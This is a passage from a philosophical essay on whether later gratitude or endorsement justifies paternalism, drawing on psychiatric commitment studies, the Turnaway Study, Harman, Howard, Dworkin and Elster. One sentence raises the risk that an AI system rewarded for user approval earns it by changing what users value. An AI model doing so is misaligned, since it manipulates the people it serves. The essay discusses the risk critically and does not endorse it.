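A recovered patient may answer every question more cheerfully, so "I needed it" may only reflect a better mood. Gardner and colleagues reason that a better mood should also have improved the answers about coercion and fairness, which did not change. This argument is convincing for fairness, which is a matter of opinion, but less so for coercion. Some of the coercion questions are about what happened, and a patient in a better mood can still remember that the police brought him in.

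The researchers mention one more possibility that they could not test. Some patients may have had mixed feelings from the start but been unwilling to admit it while others were pressing them to enter the hospital. Their later answer would partly reflect a doubt they already had, and their recorded first verdict would be less reliable than it looks. Any study that records the first verdict during a confrontation has this problem.

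### Patients who could not be found

The figure of 52% leaves out the people whom the researchers never reached a second time. About 24% of the original 433 patients, or 104 people, said at admission that they did not need the hospital. Follow-up answers exist for 64 of them, which leaves about 40 unaccounted for. The rate of changed minds depends heavily on what one assumes about those 40:

- If they are left out, it is 33 out of 64, or 52%.
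- If all of them still thought they had not needed the hospital, it is 33 out of 104, or 32%.
- If all of them had changed their minds, it is 73 out of 104, or 70%.

So the same interviews are compatible with a third of these patients changing their minds or with more than two-thirds doing so. Among the committed patients interviewed who had denied the need, 39% changed their minds. If the researchers lost touch with this group at the same rate as the rest, counting the missing patients as unconvinced lowers the figure to about 24%.

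The lowest figures are probably too low, since patients who weren't heard from again didn't necessarily disapprove. Gardner and colleagues lost most of these patients because they couldn't locate them, especially around the rural hospital in Virginia. At admission, the missing patients had been no more likely than the others to deny needing the hospital or to feel coerced.

But similar answers at admission don't guarantee similar answers later. A former patient who has become homeless, or who avoids anyone connected with the hospital, is hard to find and has less reason to say the stay was necessary. Beck and Golowka acknowledged a bias of this kind in their study, where patients with good outcomes were inadvertently more likely to get a second interview. The true rate in the Gardner study is therefore more likely to be below 52% than above it. This bias is usually worse when a hospital reports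 only the opinions of patients who return its survey.

### What "I needed it" supports

None of these results quite measures endorsement of the doctors' decision to use force, though Kane's question comes closest. A patient's answer to Gardner's question about need could differ from her view of that decision. She might agree that she needed the hospital but think that another hour of unhurried conversation would have persuaded her to go. Or she might deny that she needed it but still accept that the doctors made a reasonable decision given what they could see that night.

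Gardner and colleagues interpret their results using the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's 1993 discussion of the retrospective case for psychiatric coercion. In Wertheimer's view, later approval does not remove the force of the earlier refusal. But if a reasonable number of patients come to approve, this may show that the doctors were right not to give the refusal too much weight. He treats a patient's later judgment as evidence about the quality of the earlier one, so he does not need to explain how consent could work backwards.

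This is more defensible than saying that thanks make the treatment permissible, but competent people change their minds too. A woman who refuses a marriage proposal and accepts it two years later was not incompetent when she refused. Later approval counts against an earlier refusal only if something was wrong with how the person reached the refusal, such as a delusion or a false belief, and the approval alone doesn't show that.

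This gap is clear in eating disorders. Testa and West report that these disorders are among the more lethal psychiatric conditions, with crude death rates of roughly 4 to 5 percent in a 2009 analysis, and that patients often refuse treatment. Yet American psychiatrists seldom commit these patients, partly because a typical patient with anorexia is well-spoken, appears composed, and can often hide how far a distorted view of her body affects her thinking. Her illness may be grave and treatable, but it is hard to establish that her refusal is incompetent, as Stone requires. A prediction that she will thank her doctors later can't establish this, because the incompetence condition is supposed to limit when such a prediction can justify commitment.

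Wertheimer also leaves open what number of patients is reasonable. Suppose that when a doctor commits ten people who deny needing the hospital, he can expect four to agree later that they needed it and six to go on believing that he locked them up for nothing. Whether this is acceptable depends on what would have happened to all ten otherwise. If several would have died, six lasting grievances may be acceptable, but if most would have recovered at home, it is hard to see how the agreement of four could make up for detaining the other six.

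Coleman accepts that involuntary hospitalization can save the lives of people who are actively suicidal, but finds no evidence that its benefits last beyond the immediate crisis. On that view, a doctor has a much better case for a few days of emergency detention than for months of treatment. A patient who later says "I needed it" might be right about the first week and wrong about the rest, and a single question about the whole stay cannot show this.

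A recovered patient who endorses what happened can at least record in an advance directive what she wants done if she becomes ill again. Her next admission could then be based on wishes she stated beforehand.

### Dax Cowart

In 1973 a gas explosion in Texas killed Donald Cowart's father and left Cowart, who was 25, with severe burns over most of his body. He lost his sight and much of the use of his hands. From the beginning he asked to be allowed to die, and he kept refusing the agonizing treatment of his burns. A psychiatrist judged him competent to decide, but his doctors treated him anyway, with his mother's agreement, for many months.

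Cowart survived. He later took the name Dax, became a lawyer and married. He said he was happy to be alive, but he maintained for decades that his doctors had been wrong to treat him against his will.

Cowart was glad of the life he went on to have, but he did not endorse the treatment, because he thought the decision to go through it had been his to make. This later verdict is hard to dismiss as uninformed, because he knew what the treatment had felt like and how well his life had turned out.

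Stone's theory covers only incompetent refusals, so the case is not a counterexample to it. The case does show that the claim about benefit can be true when the claim about permission is false. Judged by his later gladness, Cowart's treatment succeeded. On Carter's theory it was never justified, because he kept withholding his consent long after he had come to enjoy his life. His doctors could have correctly predicted in 1973 that he would one day be happy to be alive and still have been wrong to conclude that he would approve of what they did.

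## Predicting that someone will be glad

People also predict what they will be glad of when they make decisions for themselves. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes choosing one evening between working on a paper and going to a movie. She realized that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. This seems like good reasoning. Someone choosing between two jobs may reason the same way and take the lower-paid one because she expects to be glad of the time with her family.

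The same reasoning fails badly for a fourteen-year-old deciding whether to conceive a child. She knows that a baby would make it much harder to get a good education. But she also expects that she would love the child and be glad she hadn't waited, so she concludes that she should conceive now. Her forecast is probably correct, but hardly anyone would accept her conclusion.

In a third case, parents must decide whether their deaf baby, Stevie, should have a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the auditory nerve so that a deaf person can perceive speech. Deafness has shaped the characters and friendships of the parents' deaf friends, who would not want to have grown up hearing. The parents expect that if they refuse the implant, they will love the deaf adult Stevie becomes and be glad they refused. They conclude that they should refuse it.

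### Borrowing a later preference

Harman suggests that people who reason this way may be relying on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. It holds that a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes two things:

- She will prefer it later, and that later preference will be reasonable.
- She will not be in a worse position by then to know the facts or to judge what is valuable.

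The model is a principle about belief that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen stated in 1984. Suppose an engineer knows that by tomorrow, with evidence at least as good as today's, she will reasonably be 90 percent sure that a bridge is unsafe. She should then be 90 percent sure today, because her later self is like an expert whose opinion she has heard early. This is plausible because beliefs are supposed to be true, and whether the bridge is unsafe doesn't depend on when she thinks about it.

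Harman argues that preferences are different, because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom a person loves. A woman who loves the son she had at fourteen can reasonably prefer that he exist. Before she conceived, the same preference would have been unreasonable, because she had no son to love and could judge only by how well her life would go if she had a child then or waited.

Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, imagines a mother who says that she should not have had a child as a teenager, that she loves her son and is glad she had him, and that her gladness does not make teenage parenthood a good choice for anyone. She is glad of the result without endorsing the decision. She isn't confused, and although someone might object that love has warped her judgment, she need not believe anything false.

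A mother's gladness that her child exists is no evidence that she chose well, because she would have been glad even if she had chosen badly. Gladness supports a choice only if the person would have been less likely to feel it after a bad choice. The mother's gladness is a little like a medical test that comes back positive for every patient, from which a doctor learns nothing. Harman's choice to work on her paper instead of seeing a movie is different. She expects to be glad she worked because working is the better option, which is also why she should work. If the paper had been a waste of time, she would probably not have been glad.

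On a weaker version of the principle, a predicted preference only makes it reasonable to have the same preference now. If the girl waits, she may have a different child in her twenties, whom Harman calls Tommy, and be glad she waited. Harman argues that conceiving at fourteen would still be unreasonable, however glad she would be afterwards, because her life will go so much better if she waits. Harman therefore rejects the common claim that you can't go wrong in such choices.

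Asking which choice would make her *more* glad doesn't help. In another of Harman's examples, Mary has four children and a career and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. But if she had the child, she would find the thought of its not existing unbearable, while if she didn't, she would be only mildly glad of her prudence. A helper who wanted Mary to be as thankful as possible would therefore encourage her to have the baby.

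The deafness case is more controversial than the other two. Harman believes that being deaf is worse than being hearing, because it limits a person's possibilities and its distinctive experiences don't make up for the loss. Howard doubts this and points out that many deaf people do too. Harman's criticism of Reflection for Desires doesn't depend on who is right, because the case of the fourteen-year-old is enough to refute that principle.

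The girl is at least glad of an outcome that is better for her son, who would never have existed had she waited. Stevie, however, will exist whether or not he gets the implant. If Harman is right about deafness, his parents can reasonably prefer even an outcome that is worse for everyone concerned, including him. A reader who rejects Harman's view of deafness has no reason to accept this conclusion.

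### When the forecast is good evidence

Harman still thinks that "I'll be glad I did it" is usually a good reason to believe that one should do something. The reason is defeasible, meaning that further facts can cancel it. She gives a partial list of four such facts:

- *The gladness would be unreasonable.* Someone considers a drug that would lead her to make terrible choices while feeling very happy with them.
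- *The gladness would rest on misleading evidence.* An explorer knows that on a certain expedition she would find evidence that wrongly convinced her she had made an important discovery.
- *The gladness would come from love for someone.* The young mother is glad because she loves her son.
- *The gladness would come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.* Someone who likes to challenge authority expects that serving in the Army Reserves would make her tougher and more respectful, and that she would then value the change.

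The reasoning is bad when such a fact is salient enough to the person. If she can't know about it, she has reasoned well but been unlucky.

Philip Pettit raised the worry that cases about love refute Reflection for Desires only where love is involved. Harman replies that once we know the general principle is false, we have no reason to believe a restricted version. Her reply seems too quick, because love explains the failures so well that its absence might be a reason to trust a forecast. Her own list of defeaters also has much the same effect in practice as restricting the principle.

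It can be hard to tell why someone is glad, so Harman recommends asking in her later article. If a father says that his life is better for having had children, and his main reason is that otherwise these particular children wouldn't exist, his answer is little evidence of whether parenthood would be good for someone else. A listener can learn more from a father who may love his children just as much but can describe what he gained and lost, and what his life would probably have been like without them.

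### Women whom abortion clinics turned away

The Turnaway Study recorded a change much like the one Harman describes. Its researchers recruited women who sought abortions at 30 American facilities between 2008 and 2010, including women who were turned away because their pregnancies were past the clinic's limit. The clinics refused these women to enforce the limit, not to help them, so the results do not test a defense of paternalism, but they do show how much people's verdicts can change after a birth.

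The researchers asked women who had been denied an abortion whether they still wished they could have had it. Snyder (2024), who directs an anti-abortion organization, quotes the results from their 2021 article. One week after the denial, 59% said yes and 6% said they didn't know. By the first interview after the birth, those figures were 11% and 1%. "Yes" and "don't know" answers together made up 7% around the child's first birthday and 4% at five years.

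According to the researchers, women's feelings became more positive as they bonded with their babies. One mother asked how she could ever have thought of having an abortion, now that she had "a lovely son". Harman's account would predict this, since a child she loves gives a woman a reason for a preference she didn't have before. But attachment may not explain the whole change. Most of the decline happened by the first interview after the birth, and some women may have begun adjusting during pregnancy to something they could no longer prevent. Their first reactions were also mixed. The Guttmacher Institute reports that a week after being turned away, 50% of women felt regret and 49% felt relief.

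People on both sides of the abortion debate have read more into the answers than the question allows. The Charlotte Lozier Institute's *Problems and Limits of the Turnaway Study* claims that after five years 96% of the women were "glad they had kept their pregnancies". But a woman can stop wishing for an abortion without preferring that she was refused one. Diana Greene Foster, who led the study, wrote that most of these women "eventually reconcile themselves to parenting". Snyder rightly objects that nothing in the survey questions supports this description. A woman who answered "no" could be delighted or resigned, and her answer doesn't show whether she endorses the clinic's refusal.

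The figures are also poor evidence that being turned away was good for these women, because the women who did have abortions approved of the outcome too. *Decision Rightness and Emotional Responses to Abortion in the United States* found that 95% of them called it the right decision at every point over three years. UCSF's *Five years after abortion nearly all women say it was right decision* (2020) describes a longer analysis of 667 women surveyed 11 times, and Snyder gives the result at five years as 99%. The women who were turned away and those who had abortions answered different questions, so their percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, a clinic that predicted a patient would come to accept what it did would nearly always be right, whether it performed the abortion or refused, so the prediction gives it no reason to do either.

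Other measures do show differences. Dan Fost of UC San Francisco reports that women who gave birth after being denied an abortion had worse health, more chronic pain and less financial stability than women who had abortions. Snyder points out that the gaps in income and employment had closed within five years. But a woman with lasting pain might still say, without contradicting herself, that she no longer wishes she had had the abortion. Like the young mother, she can think her life would have gone better with an abortion and still prefer the life that includes her child.

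The women's aims had also changed. *The effect of abortion on having and achieving aspirational one-year plans* found that, shortly after being turned away, women were less likely than those who had abortions to have plans about work, and often built their plans around the coming child. A woman who has given up a career plan may judge the denial less harshly simply because she no longer measures her life against that plan.

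### From "I'll be glad" to "you'll be glad"

In Harman's example, Stevie's parents ask whether they themselves will be glad of their decision. Howard thinks they should ask whether Stevie will be glad of it. The prediction then has to establish only that the decision is permissible, not that it is best. Howard calls the simplest principle of this kind *Predictive Glad*: if a helper can predict that someone will be glad of an act, the act is a morally permissible way to treat that person.

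This permits too much, since the person may be glad only because he is misinformed or irrational. Howard's revised version, *Full Predictive Glad*, requires that the person's gladness be reasonable and based on adequate knowledge of his situation. "Glad" is a placeholder, and a helper could apply the same principle to endorsement instead.

The repaired principle is attractive because parents can apply it without settling what makes a life go well. About nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, who may find it hard to imagine how a deaf adult experiences the world. Stevie's parents also can't wait for his opinion, because implants generally work best in children under three. But they can ask deaf adults with and without implants what they think of their own parents' decisions, and use the answers to predict what Stevie will think. Howard notes that they could predict Stevie will be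 glad without fully understanding *why*. The adults' answers would make Dworkin's wager better informed.

Stevie will probably be glad whichever choice they make, though. He may grow up with an implant and feel at home in the hearing world, or grow up signing and value his place in the Deaf community. Full Predictive Glad would justify both decisions. But some Deaf advocates believe that implants do young children a disservice, while accepting that a child with an implant may later be reasonably glad of it. The advocates might be mistaken, but the child's gladness can't show that they are. The principle would even justify a father breaking his son's legs to give him a clown's comical walk, if the son was later thankful.

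Howard replaces it with a comparison test, which she calls *Predictive Glad/Conjectured Regret*. An act is justified if the helper can reasonably predict that the person will reasonably be glad of it, and can also reasonably conjecture that the person would reasonably have regretted its omission. The test doesn't depend on how glad the person would be, so it avoids the mistake of favoring whatever would earn the most gratitude. It also applies to people deciding for themselves, who are both the helper and the person helped.

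| If the helper acts, the person will be | If the helper does not act, the person will be | The forecast supports | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glad | Regretful | Acting | Working on the paper instead of seeing the movie |
| Glad | Glad | Neither | Giving Stevie a cochlear implant |
| Regretful | Regretful | Neither | Sending Milo to school |
| Regretful | Glad | Not acting | Seeing the movie instead of working on the paper |

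Milo, the hero of the children's book *The Phantom Tollbooth*, longs to be out of school when he is there and back in it when he isn't. His predicted regrets don't help his parents decide whether to send him, because he will wish they had chosen otherwise either way. As Howard observes, they may still have good reasons to send him, since school is good for him and gives them a few hours to themselves.

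Stevie's parents also have to decide on other grounds, such as how he will learn a language, because early implants can cause trouble if they restrict a child's access to signing. Howard accepts that her test will be inconclusive in many cases, but she thinks the feelings themselves are occasionally reason enough to act. For example, if someone at a karaoke night will be glad if she sings and will regret it if she doesn't, she needs no deeper justification for singing.

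The second forecast is harder to check than the first. If Stevie gets the implant, nobody will find out what he would have thought without it. The Turnaway Study is unusual because it followed people on both paths. Allowing for the difference between the questions, its figures suggest that most women come to accept the outcome either way, which would put them with Stevie in the second row of the table.

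### The student's two forecasts

In the original statistics case, the student ends up thankful for coaching but regrets a written answer. An assistant that could foresee this would be in the first row, and both the comparison test and Harman's account would support coaching. Harman's later article uses almost the same example, of someone who knows she will be glad tomorrow if she studies for an exam tonight. Deciding to study on that basis is good reasoning because passing matters more to her than an evening at the movies, both before and after she studies. The statistics student's gladness doesn't depend on a new attachment either.

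But the person in Harman's example is deciding how to spend her own evening. Howard writes mainly about parents, partly to set aside the question of who has the authority to decide for someone else. The student is an adult who asked for something different. The test might show that coaching her would be acceptable if the decision were the assistant's to make, but it cannot show that the decision is the assistant's.

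The forecast also depends on facts the assistant may not have. If the course has no exam and the student will never use statistics again, she might be glad of written answers but regret three hours of coaching, which would put coaching in the fourth row. She could word her request for a finished assignment the same way whether or not the course has an exam, so the assistant would have to ask her if there is one.

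The test is less useful for the student who is content after a term of written answers. Suppose she would say, if asked, that she preferred the answers to coaching. Suppose also that if the assistant had coached her all term, she would have come to enjoy the subject and been glad of the coaching. Since she would be glad either way, the test does not favor either kind of help.

Harman's account gives more guidance here. Each version of the student may be glad partly because she can't identify with the other. This is the fourth defeater on Harman's list, so neither version's gladness is good evidence. The judgment has to rest on what it was reasonable for her to prefer when the term began. She wanted to understand statistics then, which counts in favor of coaching.

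### Where Harman and Howard disagree

Harman and Howard agree that Stevie's parents reason badly if they rely only on the prediction that they will be glad. But Harman thinks such a prediction is a good reason to act unless something defeats it. Howard thinks people should distrust it until they can point to some further feature of the situation that supports it, especially when they are deciding for others.

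Howard's best case varies the example of writing a paper, so that the alternative is an evening with an old friend instead of a movie. If the writer works, she will be glad of the progress, and if she sees her friend, she will be glad of the conversation and the break. Neither evening creates a new attachment or makes her into someone else, so none of the four defeaters applies. But her gladness doesn't show which choice is better. Harman could add a fifth defeater to her partial list, for cases where the person would be just as glad of the alternative, but that would concede most of Howard's point.

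The example of piano lessons also supports Howard's view. A child who becomes musical may be glad of her lessons partly because she can't identify with an unmusical version of herself, and on Harman's account this cancels the evidence her gladness would otherwise provide. Howard objects that such defeaters rule out the forecast in many of the decisions where parents most want to use it. Under her own test, parents ask whether the child would have regretted growing up without lessons. If adults who never learned often wish that someone had made them, the parents have some reason to insist. Harman's later advice brings the two views closer, since a pianist who can explain what playing has added to her life, and what she gave up to practice, is doing more than reporting an attachment.

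The case of the fourteen-year-old girl supports Harman's view. The girl would be glad whether she had a baby now or waited, so Howard's comparison test doesn't settle which she should do. Harman can explain both why she would be glad of her baby and why she should wait. Howard can fairly reply that her test leaves the girl free to decide on other grounds, which is better than giving her the wrong answer.

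The test would have a more serious problem if it sometimes supported the wrong choice. Harman considers a principle very similar to Howard's and leaves open whether it is true, so Howard overstates her position in describing her as rejecting it. The principle would fail if a person ought to perform some act, and the act would be best in every way she should care about, but she would reasonably regret performing it and reasonably be glad if she had not. Harman calls the attitude behind such a regret a "reasonable aversion". She considers whether torture could produce one but doubts that it could. For instance, it doesn't seem that a mother could reasonably regret undergoing torture if that was necessary to save her child's life.

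Mary may be a better example than torture. Suppose that if she decides against a fifth child, she will spend years wishing she had had one. Since she would be glad of the baby if she had it, the comparison test appears to support having it, even though doing so would leave her and her four children considerably worse off. Howard could answer that Mary's regret would be unreasonable, since she knows what the baby would have cost the family. But Harman has argued that Mary could know all this and still reasonably be glad of the baby if she had it. If love for her child can make it reasonable to prefer the worse outcome, Howard would need to explain why longing for a child she never had couldn't.

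## Later approval shaped by the help itself

Having a child changes a mother's preferences, but people don't usually help a woman have a child in order to win her approval. Other interventions directly change the beliefs of the person who will later judge them. In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls imagines two people of sound mind with opposed religious or philosophical beliefs, and a psychological process that would convert each to the other's view. Each objects to the process beforehand but sincerely accepts the new belief afterwards. Rawls thinks it would still be wrong to impose the process on either person. If later acceptance were enough to justify imposing it, converting both people would be justified, even though each would end up with the belief the other had given up.

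Howard gives the example of a psychiatrist who uses a treatment such as shock therapy. If asked why he may treat the patient, the psychiatrist answers that she will be glad he did. If asked why she will be glad, he can say only that he will have treated her. Howard calls this a bad form of bootstrapping because the second answer gives a cause of the patient's approval but no reason for it. Her approval is also poor evidence, like the young mother's gladness in Harman's example, because she would approve of the treatment even if her new belief were false.

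The student who is content after a term of receiving written answers is a milder case, because nobody set out to change what she wanted and she asked for every answer. But if she is content only because the answers led her to stop wanting to understand statistics, citing her contentment as evidence that they helped her is as circular as the psychiatrist's argument. Developers face the same problem whenever they reward an AI system for users' approval, because the system might earn that approval by changing what users value.

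Still, this circularity can't discredit all later approval, because ordinary upbringing involves it too. Chwang credits Haley Richmond with pointing out that parents who raise a child successfully restrict her in ways she later appreciates because of values they taught her. So a useful objection to the psychiatrist must not also apply to most parents.

### Brainwashing and upbringing

Chwang imagines a mad scientist who brainwashes bystanders so that they will later consent to what he does to them. Carter's theory excludes consent gained by warping a person's preferences, but that exclusion doesn't help much without an explanation of what counts as warping.

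One of Chwang's suggestions is to treat brainwashing as a change of mind. People often change their minds about an intervention, and any theory of consent has to include a rule for which opinion counts most. He argues that the right theory, whatever it is, should give more weight to what the bystanders thought before the scientist brainwashed them. But this doesn't resolve the case of children who grow up in a cult and later approve of how their parents raised them, because they had no earlier opinion.

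For these children, Chwang looks at how the approval came about. Brainwashing produces consent by skipping the person's own reasoning, while the man on the unsafe bridge consents because he has thought about the danger. Chwang applies the same rule to consent given beforehand, since a patient brainwashed into agreeing to next week's operation hasn't really agreed to it. He admits that he is vague about which causes of consent are acceptable.

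The rule works for the scientist and the bridge but is hard to apply to cases between them. Small children learn to share their toys through praise and repetition, well before they can follow an argument for sharing. If this bypasses their reasoning, so does much of ordinary upbringing. A cult school might have its pupils reason for hours every day about texts it has selected, while keeping out books by its critics. The pupils' approval is still suspect, even though they do so much reasoning.

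Psychiatric drugs raise another difficulty. If an antipsychotic relieves a man's belief that the nurses are poisoning him, and he then approves of having been medicated, the drug helped cause his approval without persuading him of anything. Yet it would be strange to class him with the scientist's bystanders. Chwang could reply that the drug only restored the man's ability to reason, and that his reasoning then produced the approval. That seems right, but it means an intervention may bypass reasoning at one stage as long as the later approval comes from reasoning.

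Howard's answer to Rawls allows for this. Howard agrees that the patient's acceptance adds little if the treatment simply implants it. But the treatment might lead the patient to develop new values over time, and she might then approve of it for reasons she can explain and defend. Howard points out that all values have causes, including a person's circumstances, relationships and bodily capacities. The treatment in Rawls's example is involuntary, but so is much of what parents do to shape their children's interests. A woman who dreaded piano lessons can approve of them because of what music now means to her, even though she would not care about music without them.

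Howard's reply shows that approval can be worth something even if the help caused it, but it doesn't provide a way to tell education from manipulation. Rawls's two converts may have reasons too, and each might defend the new belief as ably as the other once did. If the ability to give reasons were enough, the psychiatrist could justify his treatment by making it thorough enough to produce that ability. Howard avoids this conclusion by holding that predicted approval never justifies an intervention on its own.

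### Ronald Dworkin's endorsement constraint

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that nothing makes a person's life better unless she endorses it. He uses "endorse" to mean judging that something is good for one's own life, so his principle is more about whether help benefited someone than whether the helper was entitled to give it. He uses this endorsement constraint to argue against what he calls critical paternalism, which forces people into lives they think worthless. For example, a government that makes an unbeliever pray does not improve his life as long as he sees no value in praying.

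A government could try to meet Dworkin's endorsement constraint by frightening someone into belief. Dworkin therefore adds that endorsement doesn't count if the means of producing it made the person less able to reflect on the merits of the change. He thinks threats of punishment have this effect, so even a sincere convert's approval would not show that the threats had improved his life. He is less concerned about making children practice music, because they will probably endorse it later and will have lost little if they don't.

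This condition distinguishes education from manipulation better than Chwang's rule does. Teaching a toddler to share leaves her no worse at thinking about sharing when she is older. A school that teaches its pupils to shun doubters makes them worse at examining what they have learned, however much they argue in class. The antipsychotic passes easily if it restores the man's ability to think. The written answers are a less clear case. They probably haven't harmed the student's general ability to reflect, but she now knows too little statistics to judge what she has missed.

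Wilkinson (2003), in *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint*, rejects the constraint itself. He argues that for some important mistakes people make about their lives, the constraint is either hard to believe or too narrow to rule out as much paternalism as Dworkin wants. For example, a man might spend ten years caring for his sick brother and think he wasted them because he could have been making money. It is hard to believe that those years added nothing to his life merely because he thinks so. A defender could narrow the constraint to avoid this result, but then it would rule out less paternalism.

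Wilkinson also argues that no interpretation of the constraint gives sensible results when people change their minds. He mentions Derek Parfit's example of poets whose judgment of their own work gets worse over time. Suppose a poet is proud of his poems at thirty and despises them at seventy. If only his last judgment counts, his failing taste has removed something good from his life. If approval at either time is enough, a paternalist can ignore what people think now and wait for them to approve later. Requiring approval at both times would prevent this, but then the piano lessons and the student's coaching could not have benefited anyone who resented them at first.

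Dworkin's main argument for the constraint appeals to integrity, roughly the value of living by one's own convictions. Wilkinson replies that this argument doesn't support Dworkin's opposition to paternalism. One of Dworkin's examples is a Jehovah's Witness who asks for a blood transfusion against his religious convictions. Dworkin would let him have it, out of respect for his right to choose. Wilkinson points out that the man is choosing against what Dworkin considers his deepest interests, so respecting a person's choices and protecting his integrity can require different things.

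Wilkinson's criticisms leave the condition about reflection mostly unaffected, since someone could accept it without believing that every benefit needs endorsement. But some think the origins of an endorsement matter less. Wilkinson cites Wayne Sumner, who believes people can genuinely endorse something after indoctrination they couldn't control, and George Sher, who defends appealing to later endorsement provided that it is responsive to reasons. Both are close to Howard's position. A person who acquired a value in a bad way may still have thought it through since.

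### Learning where a value came from

On the account John Christman published in 1991, a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist the process by which she acquired it, or would not have resisted that process if she had paid attention to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

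A woman who learns that her parents picked her first violin teacher because he was patient with shy children will probably be touched. A man who learns that his church assigned members to befriend him when he was lonely, and told them to drop him if he stopped attending, may feel that his faith is no longer quite his own. Christman's test distinguishes the two cases by these reactions. It can also give different results for two people with the same history, if one is untroubled by it and the other is appalled.

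Someone could apply the test to the contented student by explaining that she wanted to understand statistics in September, that doing none of the work herself seems to have ended her interest, and that she might have enjoyed the subject with coaching. She might be dismayed, or she might say that people lose interest in things all the time. But she would probably have objected if someone had asked her in September whether she minded losing her interest this way. Christman's 1991 wording focuses on the period when the desire was forming. In later work he asks whether the person would feel alienated from the value now, after reflecting on its history, and this version favors her later self.

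An intervention can also change how a person judges interventions. If a cult teaches children that beatings are a form of love, they may grow up, learn how they came to believe this, and approve of how it happened. Christman's requirement that a person's reflection not be inhibited is supposed to deal with such cases. But someone then has to decide whether the cult's teaching inhibited the children's reflection, and can't settle this just by asking them.

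### The fox and the grapes

Approval can also change without anyone trying to influence it. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1983, uses the fable to question why a just society should satisfy people's wants if those wants depend on what they can already get. A utilitarian who counts satisfied wants sees no loss in keeping the grapes from a fox who thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor reason for keeping them from him. Elster calls such preferences adaptive.

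LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, for Elster, adaptive preferences form unconsciously, as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which a person knows that her options are limited and deliberately cultivates wants she can satisfy. A runner with a ruined knee who takes up swimming and works at enjoying it is planning her character. If she instead comes to believe that running was never much fun, her change is more like the unconscious kind.

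Elster also proposes a formal test. Let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be two sets of options that might be open to someone, and let *P*₁ and *P*₂ be her strict preferences when each set is open. Her preferences are autonomous only if there are no two things *x* and *y* such that

*x P*₁ *y* and *y P*₂ *x*.

A change in what is available may turn a preference into indifference, or indifference into a preference, but it must not reverse a preference. The fox fails this test if he prefers eating the grapes to going without when he can reach them, but prefers going without when he can't. He would pass if he had merely stopped caring whether he ate the grapes.

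People's preferences can also change because they have learned something. A man from the country may move to a city and find that he prefers it. Elster suggests checking whether the change is reversible. If the man moves back and soon prefers the country again, he was probably adapting to wherever he lived, whereas a preference based on his experience of both should survive the move. Elster also holds that if a person was free to act otherwise, necessity can't have produced the want, though manipulation might have.

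Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that adaptation threatens autonomy but argues that Elster never explains why. Elster treats autonomy as whatever remains once we set aside desires formed in suspect ways, so he can't then use autonomy to explain what makes those ways suspect. Colburn also finds three different contrasts between adaptation and character planning in Elster's work, and rejects each as it stands:

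- *Adaptation is purely causal.* Presumably character planning has causes too.
- *Adaptation is unconscious.* So is the way people come to want food or sleep, and nobody thinks those wants threaten autonomy.
- *In adaptation, drives shape a preference, whereas in character planning a person's preferences about her own preferences do.* Colburn answers with Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife whose upbringing taught her to value obedience. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient desires. Friedman thinks her dislike of the dishes may be more truly her own than her wish to be rid of it.

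Friedman's example also applies to later endorsement. To endorse help is to step back and judge it, and outside influence can shape a considered judgment of this kind even when it leaves simple likes and dislikes unchanged. In the example, the wife's upbringing shaped her considered judgment in this way.

Colburn himself proposes that adaptation involves covert influence, meaning that the person can hold the preference only while unaware of what explains it. The fox could hardly go on finding the grapes sour if he told himself that he finds them sour because they are too high. The runner can say that she took up swimming because of her knee and enjoy it no less.

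### Deprivation and the worth of what people want

The economist Amartya Sen was concerned with people who have so little for so long that they stop hoping for more. He cites a 1944 survey, taken the year after the Bengal famine, that asked widows and widowers near Calcutta about their health. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although widows were an especially deprived group. A government that relied on these answers would have spent its money on the men. Sen concludes from such cases that satisfaction is a bad measure of how well off people are, and that it is better to look at what they are able to do and be.

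Martha Nussbaum, who developed this approach with Sen, objects that adaptation isn't a problem in itself. Children who want to fly like birds give up the idea, and nobody thinks they should have kept it. As Howard summarizes her view, a preference counts as adaptive only when people respond to reduced options by preferring something suboptimal. To identify those cases, Nussbaum relies on a list of central capabilities that everyone should have, such as bodily health, bodily integrity and control over one's environment. One of her examples is Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for less pay than the men and accepted this as the way things were. Unlike the fox who stopped wanting the grapes he couldn't reach, Jayamma may never have wanted equal pay. Nussbaum can still call her preference adaptive because it led her to accept unequal pay.

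Elster's account can be applied without judging which lives are better, but it can miss people who never hoped for anything else. Nussbaum's account includes them by relying on a judgment about what they ought to want. Serene Khader, writing about development projects for women, tries to make that judgment less high-handed. For Khader, a preference is inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it under conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and she might be persuaded to change it by examining it and living in better conditions. Khader treats the label as a reason for suspicion, which development workers should discuss with the woman herself, and doesn't infer from it that she lacks autonomy.

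Donald Bruckner defends adaptation more broadly, arguing that many preferences people have adapted to their options are rational and worth pursuing, and that the test is whether the person would endorse them on reflection. This is plausible for much of ordinary life. Most people choose work from the jobs they could get and a spouse from the few people they happened to meet, and they would be foolish to distrust their happiness for that reason.

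Many disabled people say that their lives are good and that they would not choose to be rid of their disabilities. Elizabeth Barnes worries that researchers may classify these reports as adaptive because they already assume that disability makes life worse. No report from a disabled person could then count against that assumption. The same reasoning would let someone dismiss women in a sexist society who are glad to be women. Barnes argues that contentment alone is not enough evidence of adaptation, though she doesn't claim that disabled people are immune to it.

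### The clown's broken legs

The journalist A. J. Liebling reported that an old clown from the Fratellini family explained on French television why there were so few good young clowns. The clown said that when he was a child, his father had broken his legs so that he would walk comically. He blessed his father for it, but said some people now disapproved of such things. Howard calls the story supposedly true and uses it as a clear case in which later endorsement fails to justify what someone did to a child.

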